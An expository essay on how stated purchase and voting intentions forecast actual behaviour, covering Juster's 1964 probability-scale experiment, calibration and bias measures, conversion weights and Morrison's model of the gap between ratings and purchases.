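# Forecasting actual behaviour from purchase and voting intention surveys

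## What a stated intention is and how a forecast from it is judged

Intention surveys ask people what they will do within a stated period, most often whether they will buy a product or how they will vote. Companies use the answers to forecast sales, pollsters use them to forecast elections, and the US government tried for more than 25 years to use them to predict consumer spending. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a study in which 70 to 90 per cent of market research suppliers' clients reported regularly measuring purchase intentions and using the results.

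Unlike most survey answers, a stated intention can later be checked against what the person did. If a household tells an interviewer in January that it will buy a car this year, researchers can go back at the end of the year to find out whether it did, as they have done since the 1940s. Stated intentions are quite informative about behaviour, although a great many turn out to be wrong.

### What the question asks

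A stated intention is a respondent's answer to a question about what they will do. Respondents who say they plan to buy or vote are called intenders, and the rest are called nonintenders. The wording of the question varies. Interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances, an annual American household survey that began in the 1940s, asked "Do you expect to buy a car this year?" and wrote down the reply, which coders then placed on a five-point scale from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Market researchers now tend to give respondents a similar scale and ask how likely they are to buy the product within a given number of months.

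Unlike an intention, an attitude is an evaluation with no commitment to act. The same American survey also asked whether it was a good or a bad time to buy cars and large household items. The two kinds of answer are only loosely related. Lansing and Withey (1955) report in *Consumer Anticipations* that among middle-income households in 1952, 41 per cent of those who thought it a good time to buy were planning a purchase, against 31 per cent of those who thought it a bad time. In the theory of reasoned action, a standard psychological account of how people come to act, the sources of an intention include attitudes and the wishes of people who matter to the respondent. Only the intention leads directly to the act, as the US National Cancer Institute explains in its guide to these measures.

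Wishes are hard to keep out of stated intentions. Lansing and Withey warned that an interviewer who asks a man what he is going to do may instead learn what he would like to do. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, suspected that some people who "definitely" plan to buy within six months mean that they will buy if everything works out, which is most unlikely. The 1949 reinterviews suggest that some buying plans were weak. Of the people who had said they would buy a new car but had not done so, 46 per cent said, when asked why, that they had never expected to buy one. For used cars the figure was 84 per cent. Lansing and Withey could not tell whether these answers reflected glibness, repression or the effect of later events on memory.

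A plan is also different from a prediction. A driver may have no plan to replace an old car and still know that it could break down by the summer. This driver should answer no to "Do you plan to buy a car?" but give a likelihood above zero when asked "How likely are you to buy a car?" In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) give the example of a candy bar, which hardly anyone plans to buy next month but many people can foresee buying. People can also plan to do something they don't expect to do. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit may sincerely plan to stop but, if asked for a forecast, expect to be smoking next year.

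The evidence is mixed on whether asking people what they expect to do predicts their behaviour better than asking what they plan to do, though in theory it should, at least where people tend to fall short of their plans. *Expectations Are More Predictive of Behavior than Behavioral Intentions* (2015) reports an advantage for expectations in two studies, one of drinking with 152 participants and one of weight loss with 141. But the National Cancer Institute's guide cites some reviews that found a slight advantage for difficult or undesirable behaviours and others that found none. The guide suggests that expectations have little or no advantage because people are poor at foreseeing what will get in their way and often give a forecast even when asked for a plan. Many researchers use the two kinds of question interchangeably, and Armstrong and colleagues call both kinds intentions.

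### Who began asking, and why

The American government surveys began because households had come out of the Second World War holding large sums in war bonds, and the Federal Reserve wanted to know whether they would all try to buy cars and refrigerators at once and drive up prices. Edwards (2011), in *Observing Attitudes, Intentions and Expectations (1945-1973)*, traces the first survey, in 1946, to George Katona, a psychologist then working at the US Department of Agriculture. Katona soon moved to the University of Michigan, where the project became the Survey of Consumer Finances.

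Economists also turned to intentions surveys because their usual tools had stopped working. Schweiger (1955) of the Federal Reserve argued in *The Contribution of Consumer Anticipations in Forecasting Consumer Demand* that incomes, taxes, savings and home ownership had changed so much since the 1930s that relationships fitted to prewar data were of little use. Durable goods were the natural target because other forecasting methods had done worst there and because people think about these purchases for months. People buy durables at irregular intervals and can put them off, so spending on them swings with the economy. Collecting and processing the interviews took at least a month, so Schweiger saw no point in asking about goods whose purchase people did not plan at least two months ahead, such as chewing gum and newspapers.

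Katona wanted to read answers to the intention question together with attitudes and finances, as part of a picture of the consumer's state of mind, rather than use them as a forecasting device. The economist James Tobin replied in 1959 that he did not see how anyone could judge the predictive value of such answers without comparing each household's attitudes and intentions with what it later did. The Federal Reserve adopted Tobin's view and shifted its funding to a Census Bureau survey that covered only buying intentions.

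Election polling came from the same commercial world about a decade earlier. George Gallup ran research at an advertising agency, and Elmo Roper had started out by asking shops which engagement rings were selling. Gallup's first published poll, on 20 October 1935, asked whether government spending on relief was too little, too great or about right (Van Allen, *George Gallup, Twentieth-Century Pioneer*). No later event could show whether the 60 per cent who answered "too great" had reported their attitude correctly, but an election could test what people said about how they would vote. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) describes the 1936 presidential race as a risky public test that the pollsters chose for their method. They correctly called the race for Roosevelt, while the *Literary Digest*, with a far larger mail-in poll, got it wrong.

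### One person or the whole population

A forecast can predict individual behaviour (whether a given household will buy a car) or the population total (how many households will). Success at one is surprisingly weak evidence of success at the other.

In the first reinterviews for the Survey of Consumer Finances, covering 655 city households in 1948, stated intentions predicted the total number of new-car purchases almost perfectly but were often wrong about individual households. At the start of the year, 5.8 per cent of the sample said they would definitely or probably buy a new car, and 6.1 per cent bought one. Yet about half of those buyers had said they expected to buy no car of any kind, and only 57 per cent of the households that said they would definitely buy a new car did so. Cars were still scarce in 1948, which will have prevented some of the others from buying. The forecast of the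 total was accurate because about as many households bought without having planned to as planned to buy and didn't.

Used cars gave no such luck. In the same sample 2.9 per cent expected to buy one and 8.7 per cent did.

Schweiger thought the cancelling was more than coincidence. Illness, a promotion or a car breakdown pushes some households out of the market and others into it. If these shocks are random, the number of buyers in a group need not change, even if the buyers are different households. He tested this idea on new-car plans and purchases in 1949, grouping households by income and then by occupation, age or education. Groups that planned more purchases made more, with a correlation of at least 0.95 in each of the three breakdowns. The plans and purchases came from different households, so the result applies only to groups. Income is also strongly related to both planning and buying,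 so some of the correlation would have appeared anyway. The result still explains why a forecaster might trust a total built from unreliable individual answers, although the used-car figures show that shocks do not always cancel.

### Three yardsticks

Average bias is the difference between the predicted share of people who will act and the actual share. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which the behaviour occurs. For example, if a forecast is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the people with a predicted 30 per cent chance of buying will buy. Discrimination is how well the survey answers separate those who will act from those who will not. The simplest way to see it is to compare the purchase rates of intenders and nonintenders.

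Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 say that they will buy a car this year and 900 say that they will not. Half of the first group buy, and so do a tenth of the second. That makes 50 buyers from the intenders and 90 from the nonintenders, 140 in all. (Juster wrote the same sum in general form, as the purchase rates of the two groups weighted by their sizes.)

A forecaster who takes the answers at face value predicts 100 buyers, which is 40 too few. The 90 nonintenders who bought outnumber the 50 intenders who didn't, and the bias is the difference between those two numbers. A face-value forecast can just as easily be too high. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) quotes an American fertility survey in which 40.5 per cent of women said in 1970 that they intended to have more children and 34.0 per cent had more in the next five years. Among the intenders, 66 per cent had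 another child, compared with 12 per cent of the nonintenders. These intenders kept to their answers more often than those in the car example, but the forecast was still too high because intenders were much more common in the fertility survey.

The face-value forecast of car sales is also badly calibrated. It treats a yes as certainty and a no as impossibility, when 50 per cent of people who said yes and 10 per cent of those who said no bought a car. Its discrimination is respectable, since intenders bought at five times the rate of nonintenders. If a forecaster ignored the answers and gave each of the 1,000 people a 14 per cent chance, the forecast would have zero bias and perfect calibration, but no discrimination. That might be good enough for a manufacturer planning next year's output, but it wouldn't help a dealer decide whom to telephone.

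A forecast with zero bias can also be poorly calibrated, as in the new-car figures for 1948. Counting correct individual predictions is a poor test when most people do nothing. Taking stated intentions at face value gives the right prediction for 860 of the 1,000 people, but so does predicting that nobody will buy a car.

### Correcting the answers

If the errors in people's answers follow a regular pattern, a forecaster can correct for them. A conversion rule is a formula or table, fitted on past answers and behaviour, that turns answers into predicted behaviour. In the example, the rule counts each yes as half a buyer and each no as a tenth of a buyer. For the year it was fitted on, it gives 140 buyers, with no bias and good calibration. Discrimination doesn't change, because the rule gives the two groups new numbers without separating buyers from non-buyers within each group.

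Armstrong and colleagues describe another correction, which needs only totals. The forecaster measures last year's bias and assumes it will recur, which here means adding 40 buyers to the number of intenders. The two methods agree on the first year by construction, but they can soon differ. If 200 people say they intend to buy the next year, adding 40 gives 240 buyers, while the conversion rule gives 180, made up of 100 intenders and 80 nonintenders. To choose between the methods, a forecaster has to know which respondents bought, which requires either surveying the same people again or matching them to purchase records.

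Both corrections assume that people's behaviour will differ from their answers next year in the same way as it did last year. This would be wrong if the answers stayed at 100 yes and 900 no but the nonintenders' purchase rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent, perhaps because credit had become harder to get.

| Answer | People | Bought, first year | Predicted, second year | Bought, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
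| Yes | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No | 900 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 95 |

The rule predicts 140 buyers, but only 95 people buy. The uncorrected answers, which were 40 short the year before, now miss by only 5, so the correction makes the forecast much worse. Discrimination has improved, however, with intenders buying at ten times the nonintenders' rate instead of five. The change could not have been predicted from the survey, because respondents gave the same answers in both years. Most of the risk of error comes from the people who said no, because there are nine times as many of them. A change of one percentage point in their purchase rate moves the total by nine buyers, compared with one buyer for the same change among intenders.

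Lansing and Withey advised forecasters to watch whether the share of intenders rose or fell from year to year. They acknowledged that this assumes a constant tendency to overstate and understate. They thought the assumption closer to the facts than taking answers at face value, but saw "strong reason to believe it will not always be proved correct". The approach worked for a while. Early in 1951, while incomes were rising, the share of households planning to buy a car fell from 17 to 12 per cent, and Schweiger reports that the survey correctly pointed to weaker demand, though such estimates gave only a very rough idea of the size of a change. Edwards recounts that the later Census Bureau series gave no advance signal of the fall in new-car sales that began in late 1969 and did not even move with it, and that the Bureau ran the survey for the last time in 1973.

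The main questions about any correction, then, are whether it held when applied to a new year or a new group of people, and what data it took to fit. The same questions apply to AI systems. A tester can ask a model how it would behave in a situation, then put it in that situation and compare. A rule learned from such comparisons could forecast the model's behaviour elsewhere only if the gap between its answers and its behaviour stays the same in untested situations.

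## The Census Bureau experiment of 1964: buying plans against purchase probabilities

The 900 people in the earlier example who said they would not buy a car gave the same answer in both years, although only half as many of them bought one in the second year. In a 1964 book, F. Thomas Juster, an economist at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argued that such people often know their chances of buying have changed and would say so if a survey asked. The US Census Bureau tested this in July 1964 by asking the same households whether they planned to buy and how likely they were to buy. Juster published the results in 1966.

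### Buyers without plans

In Juster's notation, the sum from the earlier car example is:

x = pr + (1 − p)s

Here x is the share of all households that buy, p is the share that are intenders, and r and s are the purchase rates of intenders and nonintenders. If r and s never changed, a forecaster could predict x perfectly from p. But Juster observed that nonintenders usually account for most purchases and most of the change in purchases over time. The forecast therefore depends mainly on s, which the survey does not measure.

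Juster's main evidence came from members of Consumers Union, an American product-testing organisation. In April 1958 about 33,000 of them received questionnaires, with the wording of the question about buying plans varied at random between five groups. About 20,000 reported six months later what they had bought. *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1964) gives the figures for cars in one group. Only 8.1 per cent definitely planned to buy within a year. More than half of them had bought six months later, but they made only 24 per cent of the group's purchases. Including those who would "probably" or "possibly" buy raised the share of intenders to 31 per cent, but this wider group still made only 57 per cent of the purchases. Across the survey's thirteen products, it generally made 40 to 50 per cent. Consumers Union members were better educated and better off than most Americans,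 so the exact figures may not apply to the whole population.

Buying plans also tracked changes over time poorly. Juster reports in *Introduction and Summary* (1964) that they explained only about a third of the variation in car purchases since 1959. He then added a proxy for nonintenders' chances of buying, assuming that these rose and fell with the share of households answering "don't know". The proxy explained a substantial part of the remaining variation. However, he had only eleven observations, and he acknowledged that other, equally plausible assumptions would have given much less striking results.

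### What a yes means

In *What Does an Intentions Survey Measure?*, Juster (1966) gave the example of his own family's summer holiday, which he had not planned but would very probably take. If he took the questions literally, he would answer yes to "Do you expect to go?", "don't know" to "Do you intend to go?" and no to "Do you plan to go?". If asked his chances of going, he would say about nine in ten.

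He concluded that people who say they plan to buy mean only that their chance of buying is high enough for yes to seem a better answer than no. The question only implies this threshold, and people interpret the wording differently. For one person, planning to buy a car means having thought about it, while for another it means having worked out next year's budget and shopped around. Two households with the same chance of buying can therefore give opposite answers.

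The threshold account explains why purchase rates in the Consumers Union data fell among both intenders and nonintenders when the definition of an intender was broadened. When only definite plans counted, 57 per cent of intenders and 16 per cent of nonintenders bought a car. When possible purchases counted too, the rates were 35 and 12 per cent, although the households and their purchases were the same. The households reclassified as intenders had been the likeliest buyers among the nonintenders but were less likely to buy than the original intenders, so moving them lowered both averages.

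If people had only a crude sense that they were likely or unlikely to buy, changing the wording should not have moved them between groups in this way. The answers might instead have been mostly about timing. In that case, people planning to buy within six months should buy heavily at first and then fall behind those planning to buy within a year. If the answers reflect probability, the six-month planners should stay ahead in the second half of the year. Juster found 35 comparisons in which the two explanations predicted different results and the purchase rates differed by more than two percentage points, and 24 of them favoured probability. The clearest exceptions were all for cars, perhaps because some people surveyed in April were waiting for the new models in the autumn.

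A plan question counts the households whose chance of buying is high enough for them to report a plan, but it misses changes below that threshold. A nonintender whose chance of buying falls from 10 to 5 per cent still says no, but could give a lower figure if asked for a probability. Juster knew of one real case, from a confidential market research study, in which purchases changed by about 20 per cent between two periods. The only shift in the answers was between people who were not interested and those who were interested but had no plans.

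All this assumes that nonintenders have some idea that they might buy. If they buy only because of events nobody could have foreseen, a better question will not help. Juster (1966), in *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, found this explanation hard to believe, but the existing surveys could not show whether it was true.

### The first two trials

Juster knew of two earlier attempts to measure purchase probabilities and describes them in *Empirical Evidence* (Juster, 1966). In the first, interviewers for a study of household savings showed 97 households, many of them with high incomes, a card called the "Plan-o-meter". Its scale ran from 0 to 10, but only three points had labels. 10 meant certain plans, 5 meant "fifty-fifty" and 0 meant "no plans at all". The answers bunched at the labels. Across nine kinds of purchase, 21 of the 56 answers above 0 were exactly 5 (Juster, 1966, *Appendix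 A*). Only 10 households gave an answer above 0 for cars, yet the sample bought 14 cars in the next six months.

This seemed to suggest that people can distinguish only three levels of likelihood and that a scale adds nothing to a plan question. Juster objected that the Plan-o-meter was a plan question with a numerical scale. A household with no plan but a fair chance of buying would presumably have answered 0.

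The Census Bureau's pilot survey of November 1963 asked a non-random sample of 192 households in a Detroit suburb about their chances of buying. About 30 per cent gave themselves some chance of buying a car within six months, whereas Juster estimated from the Bureau's regular survey that only 19 per cent of similar households would have counted as intenders.

Answers still clustered at the middle of the scale. Asked about buying a car in the next two years, 18.7 per cent of households chose 5, compared with 3.1 per cent for 4 and 1.0 per cent for 6. Real chances of buying are unlikely to bunch like that. Juster blamed the card, on which 5 was the only point with a number in its description ("50-50"), while the points on either side had phrases such as "slightly better than even chance". There was also evidence that interviewers sometimes suggested fifty-fifty to people who struggled to choose.

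The forecast was nevertheless fairly close. The average stated probability of buying a car within six months was 0.17, and the purchase rate was 0.22. The 11 households that answered 10 bought 9 cars, and the 122 that answered 0 bought 10 cars.

Purchase rates will be above the stated probability at the bottom of the scale and below it at the top even if surprises and mistakes are random, so those last figures don't show that people at both ends misjudged their chances. Unexpected events can only lead a household that sees no chance of buying to buy, for example when it wrecks an insured car and has to replace it, and can only prevent a household that is certain to buy from buying. Mistakes in answering are also one-sided, because a wrong answer of 0 must understate the household's chance and a wrong answer of 10 must overstate it. Juster called this pattern regression bias. Nearer the middle,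 errors can go either way and may cancel.

### The July 1964 survey

For the main experiment, the Bureau drew a random sample of about 800 households from its Quarterly Survey of Intentions, which had just asked them about their buying plans. Interviewers went back a few days later with the probability scale and again in late January 1965 to find out what the households had bought. Juster left out households that missed an interview and the roughly one in five that the Bureau took three months to reinterview. That left 451 households with both buying plans and purchase probabilities, and his tables of car purchases cover 395.

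The Bureau and Juster had rewritten the scale after Detroit.

| Scale value | Detroit, November 1963 | Final wording, July 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Absolutely certain to buy | Certain, practically certain (99 in 100) |
| 9 | Almost certain to buy | Almost sure (9 in 10) |
| 8 | Much better than even chance | Very probable (8 in 10) |
| 7 | Somewhat better than even chance | Probable (7 in 10) |
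| 6 | Slightly better than even chance | Good possibility (6 in 10) |
| 5 | About even chance (50-50) | Fairly good possibility (5 in 10) |
| 4 | Slightly less than even chance | Fair possibility (4 in 10) |
| 3 | Somewhat less than even chance | Some possibility (3 in 10) |
| 2 | Much less than even chance | Slight possibility (2 in 10) |
| 1 | Almost no chance | Very slight possibility (1 in 10) |
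| 0 | Absolutely no chance | No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100) |

Every point now had a number, so 5 no longer stood out and respondents could see exactly what each phrase meant. The wording at the ends of the scale became less absolute because hardly anything is "absolutely certain". On the Detroit card, the choice between 9 and 10 may have depended more on how literally people took the words than on how likely they were to buy.

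The interview also changed. Respondents first practised on questions about moving house, then gave the chances that someone in the family would buy a new or used car within 6, 12 and 24 months, and various new appliances within 12 and 24 months. Interviewers were never to suggest an answer, according to the questionnaire, which Juster (1966) reprints in Appendix B. If someone replied "good possibility", the interviewer was to ask what number that was.

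The peak in the middle largely disappeared. Only 4.4 per cent of households now chose 5 for buying a car within two years. People also seem to have found the scale easier than the plan question. The roughly forty respondents who had answered "don't know" about their buying plans all gave a number on the scale. Fewer than twenty households gave a lower chance for a longer period than for a shorter one, which is logically impossible, and Juster raised the answer for the longer period to match the other.

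### Results for cars

Of the 391 households with no plan to buy a car within six months, 64 gave themselves some chance of doing so. Conversely, of the 14 households that had said they would definitely buy, 3 gave a probability of 0 a few days later. One or two such households had bought in the meantime. The Bureau spoke to a different member of the family in about a quarter of all the reinterviews, and Juster suspected that some "definite" plans had been wishful thinking.

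The average probability of buying a car within six months was 0.12, but the purchase rate was 0.17. The gap is especially surprising because strikes in October and November 1964 left new cars in short supply, which should have pushed purchases below the forecast. The average includes a 2.5 per cent chance of buying for every household that answered 0. Without that allowance, it would have been about 0.10.

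The probability scale separated likely from unlikely buyers much better than the question about buying plans did. The 300 nonintenders bought 32 cars. The 180 who had answered 0 for all three periods bought only 8 of them. The other 120, who had given themselves some chance of buying within two years, bought 24. So, as Juster had expected, most of the nonintenders who bought had thought beforehand that they might.

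The share of the 67 cars bought by each group appears below.

| Group | Share of households | Cars bought | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite or probable plan, 6 months | 6% | 13 | 19% |
| Any plan, 6 or 12 months | 15% | 25 | 37% |
| Any plan or "don't know", 6 or 12 months | 25% | 35 | 52% |
| Probability above 0, 6 months | 24% | 39 | 58% |
| Probability above 0, 12 months | 34% | 49 | 73% |
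| Probability above 0, 24 months | 53% | 59 | 88% |

The contrast between 19 and 88 per cent overstates the scale's advantage, because the second group contains more than half of all households. A fairer comparison is between groups of about the same size. Households with any plan or a "don't know" made 52 per cent of the purchases, and those with a six-month probability above 0 made 58 per cent, a difference of only four cars. Most of the scale's benefit must come from the extra detail in the numbers, which a simple division between zero and nonzero answers discards.

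Using regressions on the full range of answers, Juster measured how much of the variation in car purchases between households each survey explained, a share known as R-squared. The plan answers, including "don't know" and twelve-month plans, explained 9 per cent, and the probability answers explained 17 per cent. For used cars, which the strikes affected less, the figures were 7 and 18 per cent.

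He then checked whether the plan answers added anything once the probabilities were known. An F ratio of about 1 means that a set of variables explains no more variation than random numbers typically would. The ratio for the plan answers was 9.1 on their own, but it fell to 0.8 when probability was held constant, so someone who already knew a household's stated probabilities of buying a car learned nothing useful from its plans. The probabilities remained strongly related to purchases when plans were held constant.

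The sample was small, and only 43 of the 266 households in the used-car figures gave a six-month probability above 0. Purchase rates still differed greatly at the bottom of the scale: 5 per cent of households answering 0 bought a used car, compared with 29 per cent of the 24 answering 1, 2 or 3. Each group higher on the scale contained seven households or fewer. Among households that said they would or might buy a car, answers on the six-month scale had little or no relation to whether they bought one. Juster thought the strikes had probably weakened that relationship, since many of these households wanted new cars, but he had too few cases to be sure.

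### Weaker results for appliances

Juster had to combine six appliances (air conditioners, clothes dryers, dishwashers, television sets, refrigerators and washing machines) because so few households planned to buy any one of them. Purchase rates again rose along the scale, though less steeply than for cars. Households that rated their chance of buying an appliance in the next twelve months at 0 bought it within the first six months 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for a rating of 10.

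The probabilities explained almost twice as much of the variation in purchases as the plans did, but they did not make the plans redundant. The F ratio for plans fell from 8.0 to 4.1 but was still statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Family income also still helped predict who would buy, which suggests that people had not taken everything relevant into account when they stated their probabilities.

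Juster offered two possible reasons for the difference from cars, but did not claim that either explained it. People often buy appliances when they move house, and the follow-up interviews missed some movers. Some respondents may also not have known how to divide their chances between products. A household with an 80 per cent chance of buying just one of four appliances, each equally likely, should give 2 for each, but it might easily give 8 for each.

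He also could not say whether people had overestimated or underestimated their chances of buying appliances. The survey had no six-month question about appliances, so he compared the average twelve-month probability with twice the six-month purchase rate. Nearly nine in ten answers were 0, so the result depended on how he interpreted them. The forecast was too high if a 0 meant a 2.5 per cent chance of buying, but too low if it meant no chance.

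### Why the car forecast was too low

The answers about longer periods may help explain why people underestimated their chances of buying a car. Among households with the same six-month probability, those that gave a higher probability for the next two years were more likely to buy within six months. People seemed to give, for a period such as a year, a probability that really applied to a shorter one. Juster called this a conservative bias. To match actual purchases, he had to add 0.2 to 0.3 to the six-month probability of households whose answer rose by at least 0.4 when the period was longer. He derived this adjustment from the same households it was meant to correct, so it would need testing on others.

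Because of this bias, asking about the next twelve months predicted purchases over the next six months better than asking about the next six months did. The twelve-month answers explained 18 per cent of the variation in car purchases and the 24-month answers 15 per cent, but the six-month answers explained only 11 per cent, not much more than the 9 per cent for buying plans. Most of the scale's advantage over buying plans in the regressions therefore depended on asking about longer periods.

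Regression bias cannot fully account for the pattern, because it applies to everyone who answered 0 for six months, yet those who gave a higher answer for a longer period bought more than those who stayed at 0. It could still have contributed to the low average, since 345 households answered 0 and only 11 answered 10, so many more could be surprised into buying than out of it. But Juster found little sign that surprises mattered much in those six months. He notes in *Concluding Remarks* that households reporting unexpected expenses or changes in income behaved much like the rest (Juster, 1966).

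He also suspected that the phrases on the card made the answers less accurate. Early results from the Bureau's follow-up tests suggested that a scale with numbers alone was probably more accurate than one with numbers and words. Another idea was to ask about income, savings and the condition of the household's existing goods before asking for probabilities, which seemed to help middle- and lower-income families but not richer ones. The 1964 survey had no room for such questions, because the regular interview lasted about seven minutes and the Bureau wanted to keep it short.

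### How much a perfect scale could explain

Even perfect probabilities would not bring R-squared close to 1, so a value of 0.17 or 0.18 is not as poor as it sounds. A household either buys a car or doesn't, so a correct probability of 0.3 will always differ from the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If the probabilities are exactly right, the highest possible R-squared is their variance divided by the variance of the purchases, x(1 − x), where x is the proportion of households that buy.

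For the six-month answers about cars, which averaged 0.117, this limit is about 0.050 divided by 0.104, or 0.48. The actual R-squared was 0.11, so the limit explains part of the low score, and errors and surprises explain the rest. The limit also makes R-squared a bad test of calibration. The earlier forecast that gave everyone a 14 per cent chance was perfectly calibrated, but its R-squared would be zero. R-squared is more useful for comparing two surveys of the same households, as Juster did.

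The experiment left Juster's original argument about change over time largely untested, because it compared households during a single six-month period and could not show whether nonintenders' stated probabilities would fall before a slump. In *Criteria to Measure the Gain in Accuracy*, Juster (1966) thought that direct evidence would take at least five years to collect and possibly twenty, too long to wait before choosing a survey. He argued that a question that better predicts which households will buy should usually also better predict changes in total purchases. He could imagine an exception if the scale captured stable differences between households, such as how many appliances they already owned, but missed the swings in optimism that come with booms and recessions, though he saw no reason to expect this. Market researchers later tested the scale on many other purchases, and it is now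 usually called the Juster scale.

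## Converting purchase ratings into sales forecasts

Each point on the Juster scale is a probability, so a forecaster can average the answers and compare the result with sales. Companies more often use a five-point rating that runs from "definitely will buy" through "may or may not buy" to "definitely will not buy". The forecaster then has to estimate what share of the people who give each answer will buy. For a product already on sale, the estimate can be based on how many of last year's respondents bought it after giving each answer. A new product has no past buyers, so the company has to use the shares from other products.

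### Weights for the five answers

In a concept test, people read a description of a planned product and rate how likely they are to buy it. Morwitz explains that companies use these tests to judge whether enough people will buy a product to justify launching it. The company then applies a conversion rule like the one in the car example, with a weight for each of the five answers. The weights come from industry norms or from earlier launches for which the company knows both the ratings and the later purchases. Armstrong and colleagues point out that weights borrowed from other products are accurate only to the extent that ratings of similar products turn into purchases at similar rates.

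Suppose that 1,000 people rate a new breakfast cereal. The weights here are invented.

| Answer | People | Invented weight | Expected to try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Probably will buy | 300 | 0.20 | 60 |
| May or may not buy | 300 | 0.06 | 18 |
| Probably will not buy | 200 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Definitely will not buy | 100 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 140 |

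The forecast is that 14 per cent of people will try the cereal, compared with 40 per cent if everyone who said "definitely" or "probably" were counted as a buyer. But all 1,000 people in the test were told about the cereal, and many people outside it will never hear of it. If advertising reaches half of all households, and 60 per cent of those can find the cereal where they shop, trial falls to 4.2 per cent. The forecast covers only first purchases, so repeat purchases need a separate estimate.

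The forecast depends heavily on the weights. If the right weight for "probably" were 0.30, the same answers would give 170 triers instead of 140. Weights fitted on past launches may also be a poor guide to products that test badly. Companies have little reason to launch such products, so the purchase records used to fit the weights will come mostly from products that people liked.

### Morrison's model of the gap

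In 1979 the marketing scholar Donald Morrison proposed a model that separates the reasons ratings and purchases differ. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) calls the model influential, and several later models extend it. Morrison meant it to describe these differences, and fitting it requires purchase data as well as ratings.

In the model, each person has a true intention, which is their real chance of buying at the time of the interview. Morrison used a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how these chances vary from person to person. Two numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape, and the average true intention is a/(a + b).

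People then report their intentions with random error. On a five-point scale scored from 0 to 4, the model treats the rating as the number of heads in four coin tosses, where the chance of heads equals the true intention. Someone with a 25 per cent chance of buying would answer 1 about 42 per cent of the time, 0 about 32 per cent of the time, and 2 or higher the rest of the time. High ratings therefore reflect both keenness to buy and chance, so the best estimate of the true intention behind a rating lies between that rating and the average for everyone. For a rating of x on a scale from 0 to n, this estimate is (a + x)/(a + b + n).

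Next, something may happen before the person buys. With probability ρ, the true intention changes, and the model draws a new one at random from the same distribution. Finally, the model subtracts the average bias, a constant that covers any error pushing everyone's answers the same way, such as a habit of giving high ratings, and any change in the economy that affects all buyers. The whole formula is:

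P(buy | x) = (1 − ρ) × (a + x)/(a + b + n) + ρ × a/(a + b) − bias

With invented values of a = 1, b = 3, ρ = 0.2 and a bias of 0.10, the chances of buying change as follows.

| Answer | Taken at face value | Allowing for noisy answers | Allowing for later changes | After subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probably will buy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
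| May or may not buy | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Probably will not buy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Definitely will not buy | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average of all respondents | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Random errors and random changes lower the chance of buying at the top of the scale and raise it at the bottom, but they leave the average at 0.25. Only the constant changes the total. Even before the model subtracts the constant, people who said "definitely" have only a 55 per cent chance of buying, although nobody in the example has exaggerated. Juster had already described much the same pattern at the two ends of his scale, which he called regression bias.

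The average does not change because everyone in the model is equally likely to change their mind. Albert Bemmaor, another marketing scholar, dropped that assumption in 1995. If nonintenders change their minds more often than intenders, more people buy than the average intention implies, and fewer buy if intenders change theirs more often. A forecast of total purchases can therefore be wrong even if everyone answered honestly.

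### A straight line for durables, a threshold for groceries

In Morrison's formula, each step up the scale adds the same amount to the chance of buying. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, tested this on several existing datasets of ratings and purchases. A straight line fitted the data for durable goods. For branded packaged goods, such as those sold in supermarkets, they found a threshold and proposed a line with a bend, so that a step up the scale adds more to the chance of buying on one side of the bend than on the other.

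If the straight line holds, a forecaster can fit its slope and intercept and calculate all five weights from them. This does not work if there is a threshold. For example, a new recipe might move many people from "definitely will not buy" to "probably will not buy", which would raise the average rating but might add hardly any sales.

However, Kalwani and Silk's comparison of durable and packaged goods also differed in what people were asked. The question for durable goods was about buying any product of that type, while the question for packaged goods was about particular brands. The bend may therefore come from asking about a brand and have little to do with packaged goods. Kalwani and Silk thought that the systematic errors in the two kinds of rating probably had different causes.

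They had more direct support for the coin-tossing part of the model. In a small study in their working paper, people rated new product ideas twice on a seven-point scale. The two sets of ratings agreed about as well as Morrison's assumptions imply they should.

### Do people overstate what they will buy?

Many marketing researchers think people usually overstate their purchase intentions, especially for new products. Sun and Morwitz give two examples from surveys of American households, one about cars in late 1989 and the other about personal computers in January 1987.

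| Product | Answer about the next 12 months | Households | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Will buy | 95 | 42 |
| Car | Will not buy | 905 | 9 |
| Computer | Will buy | 250 | 123 |
| Computer | Will not buy | 855 | 13 |

Taken at face value, the answers overstated the number of buyers by more than 80 per cent for both products. Nearly half of the intenders bought, a rate not much lower than in the surveys of the 1940s. The difference was that nonintenders made a much smaller share of the purchases. In 1948, households that expected to buy no car at all made about half of the new-car purchases. Here, nonintenders made 9 of 51 car purchases and 13 of 136 computer purchases, far too few to offset the intenders who did not buy.

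Sun and Morwitz tried to measure how much of this was exaggeration. Their model uses each household's income, education and other characteristics, and separates biased answers from later changes and from other obstacles to buying. They estimate that people had about a 5 per cent chance of overstating their intention to buy a car. For computers, the estimated chance of wrongly claiming a purchase in the second half of the year was 13 per cent. They suggest that people exaggerated more about computers because owning one was then more socially desirable. Sun and Morwitz assumed that all misreporting was upwards, so their estimates cannot show which way people err.

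Sun and Morwitz fitted the model for cars on a survey from the year before, and it predicted 54 buyers among the 1,000 households, close to the actual 51. Their version of Morrison's model predicted 152, more than the number of households that had said they would buy, so it was a weak benchmark. A harder test would have been to reuse each group's purchase rate from the earlier survey, but they did not make that comparison.

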